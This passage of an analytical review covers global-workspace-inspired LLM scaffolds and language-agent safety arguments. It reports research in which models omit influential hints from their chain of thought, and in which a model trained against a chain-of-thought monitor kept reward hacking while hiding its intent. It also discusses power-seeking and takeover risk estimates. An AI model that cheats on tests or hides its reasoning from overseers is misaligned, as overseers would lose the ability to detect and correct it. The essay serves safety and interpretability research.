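The distance *d*ₖ is small when the thought points in the same direction as the centre *C*ₖ. The second line converts the distances into probabilities that the thought belongs to each cluster, and *τ* controls how strongly the probability is concentrated on the nearest cluster. *H* is the entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one cluster and highest when it is spread evenly. *T* is the Generator's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. *T*₀ is the normal temperature, *α* is the largest possible increase, and *β* controls how quickly the increase fades as entropy rises.

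In an example with three clusters, *τ* = 0.1, *T*₀ = 0.7, *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 2, a thought at distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 from the centres almost certainly belongs to the first cluster. Its entropy is about 0.006, and the temperature rises to 1.29. For a thought equally far from all three centres, the entropy is 1.10 and the temperature is 0.77.

As written, the equations measure how clearly one thought belongs to one cluster, not how varied a series of thoughts is. If the agents moved from tomatoes to taxes to trains, and each thought fell clearly in its own cluster, the entropy would be about 0.006 every time and the temperature would stay high. The algorithm does pass several recent thoughts to the entropy step, but Shang gives no rule for combining them. Averaging their probabilities before calculating *H* would fix the problem, since the three topics together would then score 1.10.

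GWA's two memories keep its prompts from growing without limit. Short-term memory stores winning thoughts and recent messages until it reaches a set number of tokens. The scaffold then extracts decisions and lessons from the record and puts them in long-term memory, a database that the Attention agent can search by meaning. The scaffold also replaces the detailed record with a short summary so that the agents can continue their line of thought. Only one winning thought enters short-term memory per tick, but the memory can hold winners from many ticks and most of the agents read all of it, so the state they share can be quite large.

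Shang reports no experiments, benchmark scores or matched baselines for GWA, so the claim that it breaks deadlocks is a prediction. Shang published the prompts and code, so others could test it. A fair test would have to control for the number of model calls. GWA makes four calls per tick and one more for the reply, so an answer that takes three ticks uses 13. The baseline could be the same model writing 12 drafts and using a thirteenth call to choose the best. Researchers could test the entropy signal by running GWA at a fixed temperature and counting how often it gets stuck.

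### MIRROR's threads and running summary

MIRROR, unlike GWA, has been compared with a baseline. Nicole Hsing, of the San Francisco company Arcarae, built it for long conversations in which a chatbot has to remember something important about the user. *Through the Looking Glass* (Hsing, 2026), a paper given at an AAAI Spring Symposium, presents MIRROR as a test of theories of access consciousness and sets aside the question of whether it has experiences.

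One part of MIRROR, the Talker, answers the user immediately. After it has replied, a second part, the Thinker, makes two more calls to the model. The first writes three short threads: Goals, about what the user wants; Reasoning, about patterns and implications; and Memory, about facts and preferences. The second combines the threads with the previous summary into a new summary of at most 3,000 tokens, which replaces the old one. This call has no access to the conversation, so the new summary can't include a fact that is missing from both the threads and the old summary. On the next turn, the Talker reads the new summary along with the conversation.

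In Hsing's main example, a user mentions having post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from an avalanche and preferring safe indoor activities. After a few unrelated questions, the user asks about a backcountry skiing trip in the Alps. The Memory thread retrieves the earlier mention of PTSD, the Goals thread flags the trip's conflict with it, and the Reasoning thread looks for an explanation, such as a wish to confront the trauma. The new summary puts the user's safety above the request for information. The Talker's next reply expresses concern and suggests other activities.

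The Thinker runs only after each reply, so the summary is always one turn behind. When the user first asks about skiing, the Talker has to answer using the earlier summary, which can help by keeping the PTSD prominent but can't include a conflict that the threads haven't detected yet.

The threads are also less separate than the modules in Baars's theory. The model writes all three in one call, as fields of a single output, so what it writes in one field can influence the next. Hsing presents this as an advantage because information can flow between threads, but it also means MIRROR doesn't test whether independent specialists help.

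### The dialogue test on seven models

Hsing tested MIRROR on CuRaTe, a benchmark by Lize Alberts and colleagues. In each conversation, a user reveals a danger such as an allergy, moves on to other topics, and then asks about an activity that involves the danger. Someone with a peanut allergy might mention that their partner loves peanut desserts, then ask whether to go to a peanut festival. The benchmark has five scenarios of 337 conversations each. The first involves only the user, the next three add one, two or three people whose wishes conflict with the user's safety, and the last adds three people whose wishes don't conflict with it. Another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, judged the answers.

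The table shows each model's percentage of successful answers alone, with only the threads, with only the summary, and with both. The figures come from Hsing's *MIRROR* (2025), a longer account of the system that includes the ablation for all seven models.

| Model | Alone | Threads | Summary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 72 | 71 | 78 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 72 | 83 | 89 | 90 |
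| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 83 | 91 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 65 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 | 79 | 84 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 71 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75 | 78 | 87 | 82 |
| Average | 69 | 75 | 81 | 84 |

The full system raised the average from 69% to 84%, and every model improved. Hsing reports the average gain as a 21% relative improvement, but the drop in failures by about half, from 31% to 16%, is perhaps more informative.

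The summary accounts for most of the gain. Alone, it improved every model's score, by 5 to 20 percentage points and an average of 12. The threads alone made a large difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3, almost none to GPT-4o, and none to Mistral Small 3.1. Adding the threads to the summary raised the average by only about 3 more points, and it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 5. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because a score near 70% on 1,685 conversations has a standard error of about one point.

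Hsing argues that workspace theory predicted this pattern, since six of the seven models did better with the threads and summary together than with either alone. But two of those six gains are a single point, and many other useful additions to a prompt would also help more in combination. For Claude, Hsing suggests that a strong model may already do internally what the threads do, and predicts that the threads will matter less as models improve.

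Hsing also argues that the gains are largest in the most demanding conversations, as a workspace theorist would expect. The average relative improvement was 21% in the first scenario and 41% in the fourth, which has three conflicting wishes. But it was only 16% in the third, which has two. The fourth scenario's average also depends heavily on Gemini, which improved by 156% from a very low starting point. If the published averages are simple means over the seven models, the average gain without Gemini is about 22% in the fourth scenario and 24% in the first. The results for the other six models therefore provide no evidence that MIRROR helps more in the hardest conversations.

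The baseline used the same models and conversations but made one call per turn, whereas MIRROR made three. Hsing gives some evidence that extra thinking doesn't explain the difference in scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning, which lets it think at length before each answer, raised its score from 75% to 77%, compared with 82% for MIRROR and 87% for the summary alone. This comparison covers only one model, but it suggests that conclusions help more when they stay available on later turns.

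A more useful baseline would be a chatbot that keeps an ordinary list of the user's needs. The prompt for MIRROR's summary already instructs the model to pick out the most important facts and note potential pitfalls, which is very close to what CuRaTe tests. A single instruction to keep such a list might produce much of the gain without threads or a theory of consciousness. Hsing also acknowledges that the study never compared rewriting the summary each turn, an approach inspired by the theory of human memory, with adding new notes to old ones. CuRaTe is the only benchmark in the study, so we don't know whether the summary would help an agent plan or use tools.

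### Inspecting and correcting the summary

MIRROR's summary is easy to inspect because it is in English. It also clearly affects the answers, since removing it lowered the full system's score by 4 to 17 points, depending on the model. Few earlier workspace systems have such direct evidence that the shared content improves their answers. Hsing did not test whether editing a summary, or swapping it for one from another conversation, would change the Talker's answer to match. The Talker can also read the conversation itself, so the summary isn't its only source of information.

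A shared summary also spreads mistakes. When a call to write the threads failed, the next call sometimes received malformed text and produced a corrupted summary, which affected every later answer until someone reset the system. Hsing recommends a fallback, such as using the model without MIRROR while the Thinker is broken. The extra calls cost between $0.003 and $0.13 per turn. They add little delay because they run while the user reads and types, which took up 94% of the time in simulated conversations.

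### Compete and broadcast as plain engineering

Other engineers have borrowed from the theory without trying to model a mind. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) uses competition to decide what an agent should do when one of its tools fails. Agents such as ReAct call the language model after every step, which is slow and costs money. Fixed workflows avoid those calls but can fail when two tools break at once in a way their programmer didn't foresee.

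Bholani's router has several small monitors that run in parallel. They check the user's intent, the risk of the request, the health of the tools, relevant memories and progress on the task. Each gives its signal a priority between 0 and 1, and the router passes the highest-priority signal to an orchestrator, the program that controls the next step. If a customer requests a $15,000 refund, the intent monitor might give a priority of 0.90 to processing it and the risk monitor 0.95 to stopping it. The router passes on the risk monitor's signal, and the orchestrator escalates the request.

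If a tool fails, the router consults a map of all the tools, in which each connection has a weight. It finds the route with the lowest total weight using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A refund normally goes through the customer database, the payment company Stripe and email, with a total weight of 4. If Stripe and email both fail, the router sets the weights of their connections to infinity and recalculates. The refund then goes through another payment company, Razorpay, and a text message, with a total weight of 6. The router calls the language model only when no route is left.

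Bholani compared the router with ReAct and with a workflow built in LangGraph, a popular tool for programming agents, on 19 scenarios in customer support, travel booking and content moderation.

| | Correct outcomes | Language model calls | Failures with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 19 of 19 | 9 | 0 |
| ReAct | 19 of 19 | 123 | 0 |
| LangGraph workflow | 16 of 19 | 0 | 3 |

The router made 93% fewer calls than ReAct. Bholani estimates that a routing decision takes about 15 microseconds and costs nothing, compared with 1.5 seconds and $0.003 with a language model. For a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day with a 5% tool failure rate, he estimates that ReAct would need about 2,000 extra calls a day to recover. At $0.003 each, avoiding those calls would save only about $6 a day, so speed and reliability may matter more to such a company than price.

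All 19 scenarios used mock tools and a mock language model with fixed responses, and the monitors never made mistakes. The scenarios show that the control logic works as intended, but not that real customers would get correct results. Someone also has to draw the router's map of tools by hand for each new field, a limitation it shares with LIDA.

The savings came from using a path-finding algorithm in place of a language model, and owed little to global workspace theory. The competition picks the largest of a few numbers, and a short list of rules in order of priority could do the same job. The broadcast goes only to the orchestrator, so the router has no workspace that all its modules can read. Bholani acknowledges borrowing only the pattern of parallel monitors, competition and broadcast.

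The router makes failures easy to see, since it either logs a new route or escalates the problem. But competition between monitors can also hide a warning. In one of Bholani's illustrations, the $15,000 refund request arrives while Stripe is down. The monitor for tool health bids 0.99 and beats the risk monitor, so the orchestrator looks for another way to pay. The published pseudocode runs the monitors only after a tool fails, so it is unclear when the risk warning would be considered again. None of the 19 scenarios combines a risky request with a broken tool. A safer design would let some warnings block an action regardless of which signal wins.

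### Why a better scaffold is not evidence for a workspace

Scaffolds can greatly change an agent's performance without any competition or broadcast. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

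ARC Prize calls these scaffolds harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations to fit the available space. The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fairest comparison is within each row of this table.

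| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the same model and effort, changing the harness added between 36 and 81 points. Astra did better at the lowest effort with the adapter than at the highest effort with the Standard harness. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness. ARC Prize reports the two kinds of result separately because they measure different things. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness.

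OpenAI had described the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize later found a large effect in the same direction in its own tests of Astra.

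We can learn a lot about memory from these results, but almost nothing about global workspaces. Both harnesses run a single model, with no specialist modules competing to have their results broadcast. The adapter also carries forward more of the model's earlier reasoning, whereas a workspace is supposed to help by letting only a little information through. Compaction resembles MIRROR's summary, but ARC Prize switched it on together with the preserved reasoning, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, which puts them at a disadvantage in a harness that removes it.

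To isolate the effect of a workspace, researchers would need to compare two scaffolds with the same model, stored information and number of calls. One would select a few items and broadcast them to every module, and the other would let the modules read the stored information freely. Neither the test of MIRROR nor the comparison of harnesses did this. Changing memory alone can produce a gain well over MIRROR's 15 points, at least on a different benchmark and with a newer model.

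The comparison also shows that better memory can leave people with less to inspect. With the Standard harness, ARC Prize could read the notes Astra carried forward and found that Astra had invented a shorthand for objects, rules and plans. With the adapter, Astra played far better, but ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that passed from one move to the next.

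## Language agents whose beliefs and plans are written in words

MIRROR keeps its summary in plain English, so people can read what the chatbot will act on next. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argues that this property makes language agents safer. If an agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences and acts on them, people can read and change those sentences. The argument holds only if the sentences contain what really drives the agent. Experiments in 2025 found that reasoning models often leave things that changed their answers out of their written reasoning, although what they do write still helps people catch misbehaviour.

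### The argument from written goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want to know how likely people are to lose control, catastrophically, of an artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Their argument has five premises:

1. A language agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences.
2. The scaffold gives these sentences to the language model whenever the agent has to choose an action, so they do the work that beliefs and desires do in a person.
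3. People, or a weaker AI system, can read the sentences and step in.
4. The language model inside the agent can't secretly use it to pursue aims of its own.
5. Developers can build AGI this way, and probably will.

The first two premises concern how language agents could avoid two known problems with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. First, designers can reward the wrong thing. A robot meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. Second, a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. An agent trained to open chests in a game with few keys also pursued keys for their own sake when they became plentiful. Designers could instead tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, or tell it that keys are only useful for opening chests, and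 rely on the model's common sense for the rest.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that nobody can read the neural network that writes the plans. They reply that nobody can read a person's neurons either, yet we predict what people will do from what they believe and want.

They then adjust an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 broke the risk into a chain of claims. Each probability in the table assumes that AGI exists and that the claims above it are true.

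| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

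The reductions are illustrative. The large ones come from reading "very substantial" as a factor of ten and "moderate" as a factor of two. The third row falls because people could detect and disable an agent whose plans they can read. If reading the plans didn't help, that row would stay at 0.40 and the totals would be about 0.5% and 3.7%. In that case the first two rows would probably be too low as well, since they depend on the agent pursuing its written goal.

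### One agent's day in Smallville

The paper's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its residents are language agents that run on GPT-3.5, and each has a written backstory. One of them, Sam Moore, wakes up intending to run in a local election. He spends the day asking people for their votes, and by the evening the whole town is discussing his chances.

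Sam's scaffold works as follows.

1. It records what Sam observes, as sentences, in a file called the memory stream. The language model gives each entry a score for importance.
2. From time to time, the model asks itself questions about recent entries and adds its conclusions to the file. Park and colleagues call this reflection.
3. The model writes a plan for the day from the important memories, and the plan goes into the same file.
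4. When Sam has to act, the scaffold retrieves the entries that rank highest for importance, recency and relevance. The model uses them to decide what he does, and can change the plan.

A supervisor who opened the file in the morning could read that Sam intended to campaign. The second premise is strong here because the model retains nothing between calls, so an intention Sam forms in the morning can affect what Sam does in the afternoon only through the file.

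Editing a goal is harder than reading it, because the goal leaves traces elsewhere in memory. Suppose the supervisor replaces Sam's goal with a decision not to run, and Sam then meets a neighbour. The entries and scores below are invented, and the three scores have equal weight.

| Entry | Importance | Recency | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam has decided not to run | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
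| This neighbour promised to vote for Sam | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Sam thinks the town needs new leaders | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Sam is out of coffee | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

If the scaffold retrieves three entries, the model gets the new decision and two reasons to campaign. It would probably follow the decision. But the neighbour also remembers the campaign, and when she mentions it, Sam's scaffold will write it into his memory again. For the correction to last, the supervisor would have to find everything that followed from the old goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report no experiment on edits like this.

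### Whether the model could have aims of its own

The fourth premise matters most for a very capable model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a "GPT-10" whose plan for a Valentine's Day party secretly serves some goal of the model's own. They think this is unlikely, partly because nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its parameters also don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. They suggest precautions such as having GPT-4 grade every plan for danger, or letting the agent act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

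The first of these reasons is less convincing now. Developers train language models by reinforcement learning to use tools and finish long tasks, and they routinely tell a model that it is acting as an agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had presented language agents as the alternative to reinforcement learning, but today's agents combine the two. A model that earned rewards for passing software tests may have learned to cheat on them, even if its instructions in English forbid it. The argument about memory is still more convincing, as long as somebody can read the memory. ARC Prize could not read it when testing GPT-6 Astra with the adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between moves.

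A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper questioned whether the approach could compete and asked why the paper did not discuss attacks on the underlying model. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had worried about such attacks in a somewhat similar scheme and proposed resource-intensive defences.

### How close a language agent comes to a global workspace

The same two philosophers also wrote *A Case for AI Consciousness*, which argues that language agents come close to having a global workspace. They ask whether such agents could have experiences, but their conditions for a global workspace can also describe an architecture. They drop two of Butlin and colleagues' requirements, a fixed limit on capacity and broadcast to every module. The table shows their four conditions, along with the Smallville agent and the redesign they propose.

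| Condition | Smallville agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Several modules process information in parallel | Doubtful, since one memory stream holds perceptions, beliefs, goals and plans | Separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans |
| Their outputs compete to enter the workspace, and both the modules and the workspace's current state affect who wins | No, because everything enters the stream | A competition function selects 50 items |
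| The workspace keeps its contents, works on them and makes them more coherent | Largely, through reflection and planning | Yes |
| The workspace broadcasts the results to enough of the modules | Unclear without separate modules | Yes, to the belief module and the desire-and-plan module |

The Smallville agent's bottleneck is in the wrong place for a global workspace. Its scaffold selects which memories to retrieve from the stream when the model needs them, but nothing has to compete to enter the stream. An agent built on CoALA's pattern would have the same problem.

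In the redesign, each module scores its own contents. The competition function takes the ten most salient perceptions and fills the other 40 places with beliefs, desires and plans, ranked by importance, recency and relevance to the situation. Sam's three most relevant memories would have to outrank hundreds of others to reach the workspace. An optional second function drops old items when better ones arrive. The changes are all in the scaffold and need no new training, so the paper calls them technically trivial. It does not report building the agent, and we don't know whether the redesign would make Sam better at winning votes.

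A list of 50 sentences would suit a supervisor well because it is much shorter than the whole memory stream, but the paper doesn't require the list to be short. It describes a hypothetical person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand, and concludes that this person would still be conscious, and of far more. That may be right about consciousness, but nobody could supervise an agent by reading ten thousand sentences at every step. Even with 50, the supervisor would see which items were selected without learning why, because the scores come from the language model.

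The two papers therefore support each other less than their shared example suggests. The Smallville agent is readable although it doesn't meet the workspace conditions, while the trained slots of Goyal and colleagues come much closer to meeting them but are hard to read. Using sentences makes an agent readable, and a workspace helps only by reducing how many sentences people have to check.

### The case for language-model cognitive architectures

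Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, reached a similar view from cognitive science. In a forum post, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, he starts from ACT-R and proposes replacing its central production system with a language model. The model would select the next step of thought, as the production rules did, and could also reason about that step. He points out that AutoGPT and similar scaffolds had already added goals, tools and a searchable memory to language models.

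Herd expected these parts to strengthen one another. An agent that fails to order a hairbrush online could ask the model which step was difficult, search its memory for similar websites, and try again with what it finds. This is a forecast, and the post has no benchmark results.

His argument about control is mainly practical. Many alignment proposals require developers to train their models differently, which costs money and which competitors may refuse to do. Companies were going to build language agents anyway, and adding a sentence about avoiding harm to an agent's goals adds almost no expense. The scaffold can repeat that sentence often enough to keep the agent from drifting from the goal, and can alert a person when a plan might violate an ethical goal or escape human control.

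Herd acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. A capable agent would produce far more text than people could or would read, so they would need other tools to find the dangerous parts. Training might push a model to hide meaning in its text. The cost of calling large models might also lead developers to move the agent's core processing out of natural language, which would leave people unable to read it. Herd did not want to trust the future to "a Frankensteinian collection of cognitive components", but he thought this approach was the most realistic chance of alignment available.

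### What became of cognitive emulation

In the comments, Herd wrote that Conjecture seemed to be working on "pretty much exactly this". Conjecture was a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022 to work on alignment. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed AI systems that reason roughly as people do, and are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company used the word "Magic" for any computation that works for reasons nobody understands. It wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to record where it did, much as the programming language Rust makes programmers mark the sections of code that lack its usual safety guarantees.

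Conjecture aimed for a system with known limits. People have long experience of what human beings can and can't do, and laws and workplaces depend on that experience. Conjecture therefore suggested testing whether cognitive emulations could replace the people in any plan without much change in how the plan works.

Herd's comparison fits Conjecture's goal better than its method. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes workflows that users can read, edit and correct, which is close to what he wanted. But it lists "agents on top of LLM" as part of the risky default path, so Sam Moore would be an example of what to avoid. Conjecture planned to write out the steps of human reasoning, use small models trained for particular steps, call large language models sparingly and keep a person in charge. This plan answers the worry about GPT-10 more directly than Goldstein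 and Kirk-Giannini do, because no single model would understand enough of the task to subvert it. The plan also brings back much of the manual work that made LIDA hard to extend, and Conjecture accepted that its path to AGI would be slower.

Critics doubted that the plan would make anyone safer. Conjecture withheld most technical details because it thought other companies were racing towards AGI. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* objected that outsiders would have to take Conjecture's safety claims on trust, and that competitors might copy the architecture without the same caution. It asked whether the proposal was "just another horse entering the race". A commenter on the forum copy of *Cognitive Emulation* thought the work was too disconnected from other safety research to matter unless Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

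It was not. In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called "Cognitive Software", and in March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing down. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI. The closure doesn't show that cognitive emulation could not have worked, since companies close for many reasons. The two 2023 documents contain no experiments that would help decide whether it could.

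Conjecture had also said that success would replace the risk of misaligned AI with the risk that people misuse it. The philosopher Yum raised this objection to language agents in 2024, arguing that an AI system that reliably does what it is told is more useful to malicious people, so alignment work may do more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original argument was about loss of control, not every kind of catastrophe. Still, the ability to edit an agent's goals makes it safer only if the people who edit them can be trusted.

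### Whether the written reasoning drives the action

An agent's plan usually comes at the end of its chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before it answers. A supervisor needs to know whether this text affects what the model does and whether it leaves out anything important.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks, but the model mostly ignored it in others, and larger models tended to rely on it less. Ablating a workspace is the same kind of test. The result means that editing a model's reasoning will correct its behaviour in some tasks but not others.

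The evidence of omissions also goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by having the user suggest an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave the suggested answer and argued for it without mentioning the suggestion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that scaffolds would not give their models biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make these mistakes when they tried it. The first reply is weak, since an agent reads emails and web pages that its programmer didn't write. The second suggested that newer models might not have the problem.

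In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates were lower for more worrying hints, such as an answer that the prompt described as improperly obtained. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

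These results weaken the third premise, because someone who read Claude's reasoning would have missed a cause of its answer three times out of four. But using a hint of this kind takes no reasoning, so the model could do it without writing about it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder cases in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, the steps appeared in its text. A complicated scheme is therefore more likely than a simple bias to appear in the text a supervisor reads. Sam would have to write down his plans to organise a whole campaign, but he could favour one neighbour over another for a reason that never appears in his file.

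*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) weighs up this evidence. It was written by more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Bengio, who proposed the consciousness prior. Its subtitle calls the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The researchers see an opportunity because current models have to use text as working memory for hard problems. They consider it fragile because more reinforcement learning could make the text less like ordinary language, training that rewards good-looking reasoning could make the text stop matching the model's actual reasoning, and new designs might reason without text at all. They recommend that developers measure how well people can monitor each model and consider the result when deciding how to train and deploy it.

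In September 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Companies have little to gain from admitting this about their flagship model, so the statement deserves some weight. It is also evidence against the idea that models' reasoning will become easier to monitor as they improve.

### Protecting readability in training

Defenders of written reasoning reply that developers can choose to keep it readable, because its readability depends on how they train the model. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions. Precautions like the plan-checking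 that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested can evidently work, even when the checker is less capable than the agent.

Baker and colleagues then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. When the pressure from these penalties was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. They recommend that developers neither reward nor penalise the chain of thought during training, even though it will then contain some unpleasant text, and hide it from users where necessary. Their experiment doesn't show, however, that avoiding these penalties is enough to keep the reasoning readable.

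A later OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), is more encouraging on that point. It found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably make models harder to monitor. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and a developer could sometimes get similar performance with more readable reasoning by running a smaller model for longer, though this used more computing. OpenAI's statement about Astra came nine months later, so the findings may not apply to the newest models.

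Herd's practical argument for language agents was that companies already wanted to build them, and that their safety benefits came with almost no extra effort or expense. This argument is weaker if the most capable models are also the hardest to monitor, because companies will then have to give up some performance or pay for more computing to keep those benefits. The alternative is to look inside the model at its network's activations, where researchers can sometimes find thoughts that it never writes down.

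## A workspace found inside Claude that nobody designed

A language model's activations are the numbers its layers produce as they process text. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a small part of Claude's activations behaves much like a global workspace, and named this part the J-space. When researchers replaced one concept in the J-space with another, Claude's answers often changed to match, so the contents of the J-space clearly affect what Claude does. It is less clear whether those contents form a single shared channel or are just a collection of influential patterns that the same method finds.

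*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the experiments in full, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is a shorter account for general readers. Gurnee and colleagues ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Anthropic also invited responses from Dehaene and Naccache, from Butlin and three co-authors, and from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Anthropic published the responses together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

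### How the Jacobian lens works

For each token it reads, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to its values. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token. The list is harder to interpret in the middle layers, because its numbers don't yet mean what they will mean at the end.

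The Jacobian lens gets around this by measuring how a small change in the middle of the network affects the words that come later. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*′(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*),

where *h*(*t*) is the residual stream at that layer for token *t*, and *h*′(*t*′) is the residual stream at the last layer for the same token or a later one. They averaged over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. To read an activation *h*, they then calculate

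lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*)),

where *W* is the model's own final matrix and norm is its usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

To see why they average, suppose, with invented numbers, that strengthening pattern A raises the score of "spider" by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three different texts, while strengthening pattern B changes it by 3, −1 and −2. Pattern B has the largest single effect, but its average is zero. Pattern A averages 1, so the lens picks out A. The idea is that A represents spiders in a form that Claude could put into words in many situations, whether or not it does in this one.

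The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector. There are so many vectors that some mixture of them might reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a mixture of a few vectors can produce, usually no more than 25. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each concept's vector an activation contains and exchange the amounts. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else.

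### Swapping one concept for another

In one test, Claude had to complete a sentence giving the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through the network. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated the swap on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

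Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that Claude identifies the animal first and uses it to find the number. If the vector for "spider" simply contained a little of "8", swapping it would change the answer directly, and both swaps should work at the same depth.

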